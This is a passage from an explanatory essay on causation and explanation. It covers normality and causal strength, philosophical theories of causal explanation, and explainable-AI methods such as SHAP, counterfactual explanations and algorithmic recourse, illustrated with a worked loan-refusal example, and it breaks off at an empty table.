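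Asking "what could have happened instead?" comes close to asking for the foil directly, which makes the result less surprising. The groups' answers were also closely related, with a correlation of 0.86 between what people thought could happen next and what they thought could have happened instead. Still, when Besch and Gerstenberg tried to predict individual choices of foil from what people thought could happen next, they did worse than if they had treated all three options as equally likely. An explainer who only asks what the other person would have predicted may therefore pick the wrong foil.

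They gave the same tasks to four language models, asking each question 50 times. The table shows the number of stories, out of 15, in which each model's most frequent choice of foil matched people's. Random guessing would match in about five.

| Model | Stories matched |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 |

Two of the models therefore often agreed with people. But no model's answers to the other three questions predicted its choices of foil better than treating the options as equally likely. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that people who ask a chatbot a why-question may need to state the foil. This is sensible advice, but the experiment is weak evidence about newer models, because two of the four models tested were small and all four had to answer with a single letter, which left them no room to reason.

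The participants also had fewer clues to the intended contrast than people usually have in conversation, where speakers can stress a word. Someone who asks why *Sally* opened the window probably wants to know why nobody else did, while someone who asks why she opened the *window* may be thinking of the door. And the participants chose from a list, whereas most explainers have to think of the foils themselves.

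### Causes that all made a difference

Even when we know the foil, more than one cause may have made the difference. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none when she needs to write down an important message. If either had left a pen behind, she would have had one. So if we ask why she had no pen rather than at least one, both acts meet the difference condition.

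In a 2008 experiment with this story by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, people tended to say that the professor caused the problem. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reports that people in a later experiment were less inclined to say so when the rules let professors take pens too. In another version, professors always took pens and assistants never did, although only assistants had permission. People still tended to say that the professor caused the problem, even though the assistant's action was the unusual one.

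Hart and Honoré had argued that we usually pick out something abnormal or a deliberate human act as the cause, and treat everything else as mere conditions. Both people took their pens deliberately, so only abnormality can distinguish them. "Abnormal" has to cover what people ought not to do as well as what rarely happens.

Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock built this idea into structural-equation models in 2015 by ranking possible situations from more to less normal. We show that the professor's act was a cause by imagining that only the assistant took a pen, and that the assistant's act was a cause by imagining that only the professor did. The first situation is more normal because nobody in it breaks a rule, so the professor's act ranks higher as a cause. However, *Following the FAD* describes experiments in which people's judgments about several versions of a simple story did not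 fit this theory. The paper suggests a way to make the theory fit, based on the idea that such judgments are partly about responsibility.

### A measure of causal strength

In *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, Icard and Knobe (2016) start from the fact that nobody can consider every way things might have gone differently. They suggest that people imagine only a few possibilities at random, and that normal ones come to mind more often. We may think of a possibility because it is likely, or because it is good. For example, when we watch someone try to solve a puzzle, we tend to think of steps that would help, even if she is unlikely to take them.

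Suppose that C and another event A both happened, and so did the effect. Sometimes we imagine that C did not happen, and check whether the effect would have failed to happen, keeping A as it was. At other times we imagine that C happened, let A vary, and check whether the effect would have followed. The strength of C as a cause is the proportion of checks that it passes:

strength = (1 − P(C)) × N + P(C) × S.

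Here P(C) is how often we imagine C happening, N is the probability that C passes the first check, and S is the probability that it passes the second.

If the effect needs both C and A, it would certainly not have happened without C, so N = 1. With C it happens only if A does, so S = P(A). The strength of C is then

1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A).

Suppose one of the two events has a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. The unusual event has a strength of 1 − 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the usual one has 1 − 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.19. If either event would have been enough, then N = 0, because the other event did happen, and S = 1. The strength of C is then just P(C), so the order is reversed:

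| | Unusual event (0.1) | Usual event (0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Either enough | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The formula also explains why we rarely mention oxygen when we explain a fire. Suppose a forest always has oxygen, and someone drops a match there on one day in a thousand. Then the match has a strength of 1, and the oxygen has a strength of 0.001.

The formula also implies that the strength of one cause can depend on how normal the other one is. In an earlier experiment, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and he rolls more than 2 with two dice. He gets heads and rolls 12. The formula gives the coin a strength of about 0.99. If he needs to roll more than 11, the coin's strength drops to about 0.51, even though he still gets heads and rolls 12. As the formula predicts, people were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when he needed the unlikely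 roll. If either heads or a high enough roll is sufficient to win, the coin's strength is 0.5 whether he needs more than 2 or more than 11, and people's judgments did not change between the two cases.

Since these results were already known, they are only weak evidence for the formula. The reversal in the table was a new prediction, and Icard and colleagues tested it with four stories. In one, Billy and Suzy enter a room at the same moment and set off a motion detector. Suzy was supposed to be there. Billy was supposed to be there in some versions but not in others, and the detector needed either two people or only one. The 426 participants each read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Billy caused the outcome. The average ratings were as follows:

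| | Billy broke a rule | Billy broke no rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Either enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |

So breaking a rule made people consider Billy more of a cause when the outcome needed both actions, and less of one when either was enough. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, which used unlikely events instead of broken rules. When both events were needed, the average rating was 5.58 for an unlikely event and 4.58 for a likely one. When either was enough, the averages were 3.89 and 4.67. Icard and colleagues excluded 110 of the 480 people in this experiment for misunderstanding the story, so the results describe only those who followed it.

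The experiments support the formula's predictions about which ratings should be higher, but not its exact values, since nobody knows how often people imagine Billy staying out of the room. The experiments also did not test whether people imagine possibilities at random, and Icard and colleagues point out that the formula could be right even if people don't. They have worked out their measure only for simple cases with two causes, and would need to extend it to cover pre-emption, as when Suzy's rock hits the bottle before Billy's.

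### Bias or useful selection

Some psychologists think people call the professor the cause because they want to blame him. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, people read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They considered him more of a cause if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present for his parents. This looks like a bias, since he drove equally fast in both stories.

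The results about Billy are hard to explain by blame. If people wanted to blame him for breaking a rule, they should have rated him higher when either person was enough to set off the detector, but they rated him lower. Blame may still play some part. In one of the four stories, Billy steals from a friend and the outcome, a car starting, is good. When both actions were needed, the theft raised his rating less than broken rules did in the other stories. The formula does not predict this difference, and Icard and colleagues suggest that people may not like to give a wrongdoer credit for something good.

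Hitchcock and Knobe argued in 2009 that selecting abnormal causes is useful because it directs attention to what we should change. The receptionist would do better to stop professors from taking pens than to stop assistants, who are allowed to take them. If either of two events was enough to cause the outcome, preventing only the abnormal one would not have prevented the outcome, so there is less reason to single it out.

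But the abnormal cause is not always the one we can change. In a country where the government has never kept food reserves and nobody expects it to, a drought is the abnormal cause of a famine. Nobody can prevent the drought, but the government could store grain. People who disagree about what is normal may choose different causes even if they agree on all the facts. Icard and colleagues cite a study in which people with opposite views about abortion and euthanasia also disagreed about whether those who performed them had caused a further outcome.

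Naming only the professor is therefore a mistake if someone wants to know what the receptionist's problem depended on, because it depended just as much on the assistant. But the professor is the right answer if the question is why things went wrong rather than as they should have, with the rule about pens supplying the foil. We probably understand the question to Willie Sutton in the same way, because we expect people not to rob anyone. But the explainer has to know which rules the asker takes for granted. A head of department wondering whether to keep providing free pens would need to hear about the assistant too.

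## Whether a complete causal account would be an explanation

An icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car together cause a crash. Each of these has causes, such as the childhood events that made the driver reckless, and those causes have causes too. In *Causal Explanation*, David Lewis (1986) calls all of this the causal history of the crash. His main thesis is that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. If he is right, anyone who knew the whole history would have the whole explanation, and there would be no deep difference between finding causes and explaining.

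One person may call the bald tyre the cause of the crash, another the drunkenness, and another the bad upbringing. Lewis thinks they agree about what the causal history contains but care about different parts of it, perhaps the most blameworthy part or the easiest to put right. The birth of the driver's grandmother is also part of that history, though hardly anyone would have a reason to mention it.

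Lewis also borrows Bromberger's distinction between an explanation as an act, which someone gives and which takes time, and an explanation as a piece of information, which somebody may or may not know. Sherlock Holmes has explained the clues once he has solved the crime, even if he keeps the solution to himself.

This removes much of the conflict with Miller, who denied that displaying a chain of causes amounts to explaining. The display can contain the information even if it is not an act of explaining. The specialist's knowledge of Johansson's illness is also an explanation in this second sense.

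The discovery of AIDS seems to support Lewis. In 1981 doctors in Los Angeles and New York noticed a cluster of formerly rare illnesses, mainly in young men, and began to look for the explanation. Humphreys, in *Scientific Explanation*, argues that they were looking for a cause, not for an argument or a set of sentences. They could answer why-questions, and tell drug users, health officials and researchers the parts that interested each group, only after they had found the virus. But we could equally say that the doctors looked for a cause, found one, and then used it to explain the illnesses. Both descriptions fit the same events, so part of this dispute is about the word "explanation".

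Even a complete list of causes has to record which ones made the event more likely and which made it less likely. Bubonic plague kills 50% to 90% of untreated people, but only 5% to 10% of those who get suitable antibiotics. Suppose Albert catches plague, takes the antibiotic tetracycline and dies. It would be absurd to say that he died because of the plague and the tetracycline. Humphreys would say that he died because of the plague, despite the tetracycline. This distinction concerns the causes, not the audience, so Lewis could accept the correction.

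### How little information is enough

An answer can give information about a causal history without naming a cause. Suppose someone asks why a CIA agent was there when a head of state dropped dead, and is told that it was a coincidence. Lewis counts this answer as explanatory because we learn from it that no plot was involved. He finds a little information even in the answer that opium makes people sleepy because of its soporific virtue, since this rules out the possibility that opium does nothing and that the merchants secretly give a real sleeping drug to everyone who takes it.

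According to the encyclopedia entry by Skow, Lewis's test for an explanation is whether a statement rules out at least one complete hypothesis about what the causes were. This test counts some strange statements as explanations. If a man breaks a window with a bat, "it broke because there are no ghosts" passes, since it rules out every hypothesis on which a ghost helped him. One could reply that this explanation is true and sounds false only because everybody already knows there are no ghosts. But suppose that nothing causes a radium atom to decay. "It decayed because its decay had no cause" also passes, and the person who asked may well not have known it, yet it sounds like a reason to think that the decay has no explanation.

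The radium example is a serious problem for Lewis because he cannot attribute it to conversational norms. If true and surprising information about causes can fail to explain, we need a further rule for picking out the information that does explain. That rule might still not depend on the listener.

### What would have made a difference

James Woodward requires an explanation to show how things would have been different if someone had intervened. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his account, an explanation needs a generalisation E = f(C) and the actual value of C. Together these must imply the actual value of E, and the generalisation must also give the right value of E under at least some interventions on C.

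By Hooke's law, for example, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone stretches it. If the force is 50 newtons for each metre, a spring stretched by 0.1 metres pulls back with 5 newtons. The law explains this force because we can also use it to work out that the force would be 10 newtons at 0.2 metres. It stops holding if someone stretches the spring until it breaks, but for Woodward a generalisation can explain without holding everywhere. An explanation is deeper if it answers more questions about what would happen if conditions were different. Galileo's law relates a falling stone's speed to how long it has been falling, while we can use Newton's laws to work out also how fast it would fall if the Earth were heavier.

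The absence of ghosts fails Woodward's test, since knowing about it doesn't help us keep the window from breaking. The test does not depend on what anyone is ignorant of. Someone who has found out how E depends on C, and knows the value of C, has everything Woodward requires, so Woodward's account brings causal inference and causal explanation about as close together as they can get.

Skow thinks the test is too strict. Suppose the man with the bat has friends in hiding who would have broken the window at the same moment and in the same way if he had not. Surely the window broke because he hit it, but stopping him would have made no difference. This resembles the case of Suzy and Billy, and Woodward could borrow Halpern's solution. If we hold fixed that the friends did nothing, the blow does make a difference.

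Michael Strevens removes unneeded premises for a similar reason. He wants to keep only the physical influences that made a difference to whether the event happened. When a rock breaks a window, many things affect exactly how the window shatters, down to the shape of the splinters. If we only want to know why it shattered, we can drop nearly all of them and replace the rock's exact weight with "heavy enough". On this view, a complete causal account contains an explanation of the event, along with many details that don't help explain it. We can separate the two without knowing who is asking, as long as we know what they want explained.

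The difficulty is knowing when to stop removing detail. A sonic boom would also have shattered the window, so "a rock or a sonic boom hit it" would guarantee the result. Strevens excludes such premises by requiring the different ways a premise could be true to be physically similar. The encyclopedia reports doubts about whether physics can settle what counts as similar enough. Biologists use one pair of equations to explain the rise and fall of many predator and prey populations, though lions hunting zebras have little in common physically with spiders catching flies. Strevens has to call these explanations shallow unless the biologists take the underlying mechanisms for granted, but the biologists seem content with the explanations as they are.

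### Reasons, and why they are reasons

Skow (2017), in *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation*, defends the simpler theory that the reasons why an event happened are its causes, with an exception for events that occur in virtue of some more basic fact. He thinks that many supposed counterexamples confuse a reason why something happened with a reason why something else is a reason. In one example, Jill throws a rock at a window, and Joan catches it in her mitt. The window is intact because Joan stuck out her mitt. That is a reason only because Jill threw the rock, but nobody would say that the window is intact because Jill threw a rock at it.

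Skow treats laws of nature in the same way. A rock dropped from 1 metre lands at about 4.4 metres per second, and the reason it lands at that speed is the height. The law *s* = √(2*dg*), which relates the speed *s* to the height *d* and the acceleration of free fall *g*, is the reason why the height is a reason. People mention the law because they expect the listener to ask next why the height matters. Skow compares this to replying "he's sick" when someone asks whether Caleb is coming to a party, which is a good response even though the answer to the question is strictly "no".

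Johansson's friend is a good test of this theory because she already knew that he had worked with asbestos, and knowing it did not help her. Skow can say that she still lacked the answer, since she did not know that the job was the reason. But the only way to show her this was to tell her what asbestos does, which by Skow's account belongs to a different question. Skow can define an answer without mentioning the asker, but he has to consider her to account for what people actually say when they explain.

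### Putting explanation first

Lewis, Woodward, Strevens and Skow all assume that causes come first and that an explanation is a report of them. Michael Scriven suggested the reverse in 1966. He wrote that when we look for causes, we are looking for explanations in terms of a few factors, and that whatever fills the gap in the inquirer's understanding counts as an explanation. Others have turned this into a theory of causation on which, roughly, we may say that C caused E if citing C would explain E to someone who shares our beliefs and standards of evidence.

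This theory deals well with things that did not happen. Suppose a plant dies because a neighbour forgot his promise to water it. The plant would also have lived if the Pope had watered it, so by a simple counterfactual test his failure to do so was a cause too. Lewis accepted such causes and thought we just have no reason to mention them. But most people would call it false, not just pointless, to say that the Pope caused the plant to die. If causes are whatever explains, the Pope's failure was not a cause, because nobody expected him to water the plant and so it does not explain the death.

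However, asbestos was giving people cancer long before anyone could have explained this to anyone else. A defender can reply that the explanation would have succeeded among people who knew all the facts, but those facts would seem to include what causes what. The standards of evidence raise a similar problem. They are supposed to prevent us from explaining a flagpole's height by its shadow, because they require us to check that the causation does not run the other way. We cannot check this unless we already have some idea of what causation is.

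### Bridges, strawberries and sons

Lewis's thesis would be false if some explanation of an event gave no information about causes. Eighteenth-century Königsberg had seven bridges joining four pieces of land, and in 1736 Leonhard Euler proved that no walk could cross each bridge exactly once. Whenever a walker passes through a piece of land, she uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. For such a walk to be possible, every piece of land must therefore have an even number of bridges, except perhaps those where the walk starts and ends. In Königsberg the numbers were 5, 3, 3 and 3, all odd.

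Anyone who failed to complete the walk failed for this reason, whatever route they took. A causal theorist can point out that the city could have made the walk possible by adding one bridge between any two pieces of land, which would have left only two with an odd number of bridges. The layout therefore makes a difference in Woodward's sense. Woodward does not count the explanation as causal, however, because the connection between the layout and the possible walks is mathematical. Strevens does, because he thinks the mathematics only represents how the layout limits where people can go.

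In Marc Lange's example, a mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children, and the arithmetic seems to explain why without any help from the physical layout. Skow thinks such examples confuse his two kinds of reason. Presumably she failed because she had 23 strawberries and three children, and the arithmetic is why those facts are reasons. This works well if the person asking does not know how many strawberries there were. It is less convincing if he knows both numbers but cannot do the division, because he then needs to hear only the arithmetic.

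Skow, in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?*, argued that several well-known examples of supposedly non-causal explanations are causal. Dellsén (2016), in *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)*, replied that the argument relied on too permissive a theory of causal explanation. This complaint is reasonable, because if almost any statement counts as giving information about causes, it is not surprising that the supposed counterexamples do too.

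The philosopher Elliott Sober uses the example of why there are nearly as many men as women. R. A. Fisher explained this by natural selection. Every child has one father and one mother, so if 100 men and 200 women have 400 children between them, the men have four each on average and the women two. Parents who tend to have sons will then have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until the numbers are equal. If men outnumber women, a tendency to have daughters will spread instead. Sober says that this is not a causal explanation because it shows that almost any starting point would have led to the population's present state, without describing how the population actually reached it.

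Skow replies that the cause is that the population was never all male or all female, and that Fisher showed why this is a reason for the balance. Woodward replies, more informatively, that the balance depends on how much parents have to invest in a son or a daughter. If sons required more investment, there would be fewer of them. In any case, Sober asks too much of a causal explanation. A marble released anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. We explain this by citing two causes, gravity and the shape of the bowl, without describing the marble's path.

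### Explaining a fact about numbers

Lewis's thesis is only about events, so an explanation of a purely mathematical fact does not refute it. Halpern's attempt to cover such explanations shows how much of the methods of causal modeling can be used without causes. To explain why 4373 is the sum of two squares, Halpern uses one variable for whether the number is prime, another for whether it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and a third for whether it is the sum of two squares.

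The asker knows Fermat's two-squares theorem and that 4373 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but not whether 4373 is prime. She also doesn't know whether it would still be the sum of two squares if it were not prime, since 25 is such a sum and 33 is not, though both leave a remainder of 1. Halpern therefore includes two models in the asker's epistemic state, which differ only on this second question.

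"It is prime and leaves a remainder of 1" then meets his definition of an explanation. The remainder alone would not guarantee that the number is the sum of two squares, and although being prime would be enough given what she knows, it is not a cause in the model where the number would have been the sum of two squares anyway.

Someone could also answer that 62² + 23² = 4373. This guarantees the result too, but it is only a partial explanation, because the asker considers it possible that 4373 would have been the sum of two squares even if those two had not added up to it. The theorem is therefore the better explanation under the definition, which is also Halpern's view.

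We could treat the strawberries similarly, describing the man who cannot do the division by including a context in which 23 is divisible by three. But Halpern gets his result by putting mathematical facts where causes usually go, which he can do because the asker is ignorant of them. It does not follow that numbers cause anything. If anything, the example suggests that explanation has more to do with what the asker does not know than Lewis allowed.

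### Newton's quarrel with Leibniz

Isaac Newton wrote that he had explained the motions of the heavens and the sea by gravity, but had not found the cause of gravity. Gottfried Leibniz objected to the idea that bodies could act on each other across empty space, and denied that the theory explained anything. Jansson (2014), in *Causal Theories of Explanation and the Challenge of Explanatory Disagreement*, uses this dispute to argue against causal theories of explanation. If only causal information explains, Leibniz's objection is easy to understand, but Newton was confused to claim an explanation while leaving the cause open.

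Woodward would say that Newton did know about causes in a broad sense, because we can use his theory to work out how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away. Jansson replies that we cannot use Woodward's test without some causal knowledge, because we have to know that an intervention on the moon's distance would affect the tides only through that distance. We cannot work out the direction of influence from the law of gravitation alone. For example, we can use the law to calculate the sun's mass from the planets' motion, but that motion does not explain why the sun has that mass.

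Jansson argues that causal theories would lose one of their main advantages if their defenders compromised by admitting that laws can sometimes explain without causes. Causal theories dealt with the flagpole by requiring explanations to follow the direction of causation. If a law can explain by itself, we need some new reason why we cannot explain the sun's mass by deducing it from the planets' motion. Strevens has a similar problem with a collapsing star that stops shrinking because the exclusion principle, a law of quantum mechanics, rules out any further collapse. According to Jansson, Strevens thinks that the principle makes the star stop without causing it to, but has no account of what this relation is.

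Newton's position may be less puzzling than Jansson suggests. Someone can believe that the moon affects the tides without knowing what makes masses attract each other. In Skow's terms, Newton knew the reason for the tides but not why it was a reason. Jansson's argument is stronger for entangled particles in quantum mechanics. We can learn about one particle's spin by measuring the other's, even if they are too far apart to be connected by a signal no faster than light. Woodward denies that we can intervene on one spin to change the other, though one might want to say that measuring one explains the other's spin.

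### Two theorems about explaining AI

The idea that causal knowledge is all an explanation needs has a recent defender in computer science. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers who try to explain AI systems disagree about methods because they have not agreed on a standard of correctness. Karimi thinks the standard should be the true causal model, meaning the structural-equation model that correctly describes the system. The argument begins with six questions, which correspond to the levels of Pearl's ladder:

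| Subject | Questions | Level |
|---|---|---|
| The data | What explains their distribution? What factors generate them? | Seeing |
| The AI model | How does it turn inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms work? | Doing |
| A decision | Why this output for this input? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | Imagining |

Karimi defines an answer as "accurate and complete" if it is exactly what the true causal model predicts. The first theorem is that full access to this model is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely, provided the model has no loops or unmeasured confounders. The proof goes through the levels in turn. The equations and the probabilities of the contexts together determine how often everything occurs and what would happen under any intervention. For a single decision, we can follow the same three steps as for Karl, changing the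 input instead of the drug.

The second theorem is that the true model is also necessary. Any model that differs from it in an equation, or in the probabilities of the contexts, must give a wrong answer to at least one of the six questions. To prove this, Karimi assumes that any two different models under consideration disagree on at least one question. The theorem adds little to this assumption, since the true model's answers are correct by definition and any model that disagrees with one of them must be wrong.

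It also establishes less than "necessary" suggests. Suppose Karl's hospital could use either of two models that predict the same results for every possible trial and differ only on whether the drug cured him. At least one of them is false, but a doctor who wants to know the average effect would get the right answer from either. So a false model must give a wrong answer to some question, though perhaps not to the one somebody asked.

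Karimi denies that the argument is a tautology, and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but which defines how well any prediction could do. The comparison is fair, since defining an ideal can be useful. But the ideal classifier is best only by a chosen measure of error, and Karimi's measure is agreement with the true model, which does not include a foil, a level of detail or an audience. We therefore cannot use the proof to decide whether to explain the label "beetle" by the creature's eyes or by its legs, or whether to describe the eyes or the pixels.

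The first theorem has an odd consequence for neural networks. Karimi treats a network as a causal model, with its layers and outputs as the variables and the input as the context. The engineers who built the network know all its equations. By Karimi's definition, they can therefore give accurate and complete answers about how it works and why it gave a certain output by listing every step of the calculation, even though few of them would say they understand it.

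Karimi largely accepts this. People can't keep track of billions of small components, so researchers have to group them into larger variables that people can understand. Even a perfect causal model of the pixels in an image would be unhelpful without this grouping. Karimi also grants that there is no single correct way to divide a system into variables. How much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on what the user wants to do. Methods that only find correlations may be enough for someone looking for patterns or biases.

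Karimi also reports the objection that structural equations may be the wrong way to represent how people think about causes. People ask what would have happened if an object had not been there, or if a reasonable person had acted differently, and such questions are hard to express with a fixed set of variables. Karimi answers that researchers could add more abstract levels to the models, but regards this work as unfinished. In the meantime, Karimi advises researchers to let users correct and refine an approximate model, and to concentrate on causes users can understand and act on. This is sensible, but it means choosing causes according to who the explanation is for, and neither theorem provides a way to do that.

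## Explaining a refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants by taking their income in thousands, adding twice the number of years they have spent in their present job, and subtracting their debt in thousands:

score = income + 2 × job years − debt.

A computer approves every loan applicant who scores at least 50 and refuses everyone else. Maria earns 40,000, has been in her job for three years and owes 10,000. She scores 40 + 6 − 10 = 36, so she does not get the loan.

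We know the lender's whole rule and can work out the result for any applicant. By the standard in Karimi's theorems, we have everything we need to explain the decision. But Maria could mean several things by "why did you refuse me?", and we can't tell from the rule which one she means. Researchers in explainable AI have developed several methods for answering such questions. This rule is simple enough that we can check the methods' results by hand.

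### Maria and the average applicant

Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a score for how much it contributed to the output. One popular kind uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee adapted the idea to machine learning in a method called SHAP.

We first need somebody to compare Maria with. Suppose the average applicant earns 50,000, has eight years in the job and owes 6,000, which makes a score of 60. We start from these values, replace them with Maria's one at a time, and note how much the score changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order of the steps, so we go through every possible order and take the average. Here the order makes no difference, because the rule only adds and subtracts:

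- Income: 40 − 50 = −10
- Job years: 2 × (3 − 8) = −10
- Debt: −(10 − 6) = −4

The total is −24, which is the difference between Maria's score and the average.

This explains why Maria's score is below average, but not quite why the lender refused her. To explain the refusal, we can apply the same method to the decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. An average applicant would still get the loan with any one of Maria's three values, but would be refused with any two, so the second replacement always turns approval into refusal. Each feature comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets −1/3, and her debt now counts for as much as her income.

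By Halpern's definition of an actual cause, her debt did not cause the refusal. If she had owed nothing, she would have scored 46 and still failed. A higher income alone would have been enough for her to pass, and so would more years in the job, so her income and her time in the job are each a cause. Halpern also requires that a cause have no superfluous parts, so we cannot add the debt to either of them.

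The attributions also depend on whom we compare Maria with. She has a colleague with the same income and debt who has been in the job for ten years, scored exactly 50 and got a loan. If she asks why the lender approved her colleague but not her, we should compare her with the colleague instead of the average applicant. The attributions are then −14 for job years and 0 for both debt and income, even though a higher income would have got her the loan. Choosing whom to compare her with is therefore a way of choosing a foil, and "income: −10" means little to someone who doesn't know the comparison.

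An attribution also describes the lender's rule, not why people repay their loans. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, point out that a model's inputs always cause its prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat them as causes of the outcome it predicts. The lender may count years in a job because people who stay in their jobs have usually repaid. If this pattern exists only because cautious people tend to do both, staying longer would raise Maria's score without making her any more likely to repay. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, say that the changes SHAP makes to the inputs do not generally establish causal relations, though they can suggest causes for researchers to test.

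### The smallest change that would have worked

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed telling people what would have had to be different for them to get the decision they wanted, which they called a counterfactual explanation. Maria would have got the loan if she had earned 54,000, since 54 + 6 − 10 = 50. They hoped such explanations would help people understand a decision, challenge it, or get a better one next time. A lender could provide one without revealing how its model works.

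To find such an explanation, a computer searches for an imaginary applicant x′ who is as similar as possible to the real applicant x and would get the loan:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to score(x′) ≥ 50.

Which change is nearest depends on how we measure distance. If one year in the job counts as much as 1,000 of income, the change in job years is nearer, because Maria needs either seven more years in the job or 14,000 more income, which counts as 14 years. But we might instead divide each change by how much applicants typically differ, say 15,000 in income and five years in the job. The income change is then 14/15, or about 0.93, and the change in job years is 7/5, or 1.4, so the income change is nearer.

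Maria would also have got the loan if she had owed nothing and either earned 44,000 or been in the job for two more years. All these statements are true, so a lender could pick whichever suited it best. For example, it might prefer to mention her income if customers were likely to resent how much job years count.

Bjøru and colleagues warn that "counterfactual" means something different in causal inference. To produce a counterfactual explanation, we only have to put a new number into the lender's rule. In Pearl's sense, we would also have to work out what else would have been different in Maria's life if she had earned more.

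### If Maria changes jobs

Suppose Maria reads the explanation, finds a new job that pays 54,000 and applies again. Her years in the job have gone back to zero, so she scores 54 + 0 − 10 = 44, and the lender refuses her again. To get the loan in a new job, she would need to earn 60,000.

What the lender told her was true. If her old employer had raised her pay to 54,000, she would have got the loan. To see what went wrong, we need a second causal model, of Maria's working life. Let C be 1 if she moves to the new job and 0 if she stays:

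income = 40 + 14C

job years = 3 × (1 − C).

The explanation described the intervention do(income = 54), which leaves her job years at 3. But Maria can't set her income directly. She can only decide whether to change jobs, and do(C = 1) affects both her income and her job years.

In 2020 and 2021, Karimi and colleagues argued that advice to people like Maria should take such causal relations into account. Algorithmic recourse means finding something a person can do, preferably with little effort, to get a different decision. Karimi distinguishes the model that makes the decision from the causal model of the world, but classifies "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about the decision. This classification seems incomplete, because Maria's answer depends as much on how she can raise her income as on the lender's rule.

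A causal model can also make the advice more encouraging. Suppose her present employer raises her pay to 50,000, and she pays off 2,000 of her debt over the next year. By then she has been in the job for four years and scores 50 + 8 − 8 = 50, so she gets the loan with 4,000 less income than the explanation said she needed. Changing jobs may not have been a mistake either. If nothing else changes, she will qualify after three years in the new job, whereas on her old salary she would have had to wait seven.

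Maria could therefore get any of these answers, depending on what she asks:

| Maria's question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why is my score below average? | Income −10, job years −10, debt −4 |
| Why did my colleague get a loan when I didn't? | You have spent seven fewer years in the job |
| What income would have been enough? | 54,000 |
| What would I have to earn in a new job? | 60,000 |

Recourse differs from explanation because, according to Bjøru and colleagues, it considers only things a person can change, and only the future results of changing them. If the lender had also subtracted points for Maria's age, a method for finding recourse would ignore this, since she can't become younger. But she might want to know about that deduction most of all, especially if it was illegal. Conversely, a friend at the bank could tell her exactly what to do without knowing why the lender refused her.

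The lender would also probably struggle to get a causal model of Maria's life. It knows its own rule, but not whether her employer would give her a raise. Maria has a better idea of that, so it may be more useful to let her try different figures in the lender's rule and decide which she could achieve. Even then, the lender might change the rule before she applies again.

### When nobody can check the explanation

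We can check all of Maria's answers because we know the rule. We can't do this for most AI systems, which is why Karimi wanted a standard of correctness. Schuster and Boge suggest instead that we trust an explanation more if different methods give the same one in comparable contexts. But all the methods could be wrong in the same way, so Schuster and Boge first require each method to be consistent by itself. If an applicant who earned 41,000 but was otherwise just like Maria got completely different attributions, we would have reason to distrust the method.

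However, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. LIME, another popular method, fits a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a particular case. For Maria's score, it would give roughly the lender's own weights of 1, 2 and −1, which are the same for every applicant. The Shapley values were −10, −10 and −4. Both results are correct, because LIME's weights describe how the score changes with each feature, while the Shapley values describe how Maria differs from the average. Schuster and Boge can accept this, since they require agreement only in comparable contexts and think that different explanations suit different purposes. But we have to know what question each method is used to answer before we can use agreement as a test.

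Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, including Karimi, make a more radical criticism in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). They consider explanations produced after the fact, often with a second, simpler model that imitates the original. They argue that if the simpler model matched the original completely, we would already understand the original and would not need the explanation. If it does not match, the explanation is unfaithful, or we cannot tell whether it is faithful.

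This is a problem for methods that rely on a second model, but a counterfactual explanation does not need one. However complicated the lender's model was, we could find out whether an income of 54,000 would have been enough by changing only the income and running the model again. We would learn very little about how the model works, but the answer would be true.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite a review by Hoffman of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations. Systems that users could interact with helped most but were uncommon. Afroogh and colleagues want experts to put less effort into explaining AI systems and more into testing and certifying their results. That would help a bank's managers, who need to know how often the system is right, but not an applicant who suspects that the bank has the wrong figure for her debt.

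### Whether contrasts improve decisions

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people making decisions with an AI's advice. The 628 American participants had to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people such as Natalie, who is 62 and not very active, wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and enjoys indoor group activities.

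The AI recommended pilates. Some participants got a one-sided explanation that pilates suited Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences. Others got a contrastive explanation that many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but that pilates was better for flexibility. The researchers predicted what people would choose with a second model, which they had trained on answers people gave without help. In a third version, participants chose first, and the explanation compared the AI's choice with their own.

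Everyone did five tasks alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, and then another five alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, adjusted for how well people did in the first five tasks:

| Help in the middle 14 tasks | Middle tasks | Last five tasks, alone |
|---|---|---|
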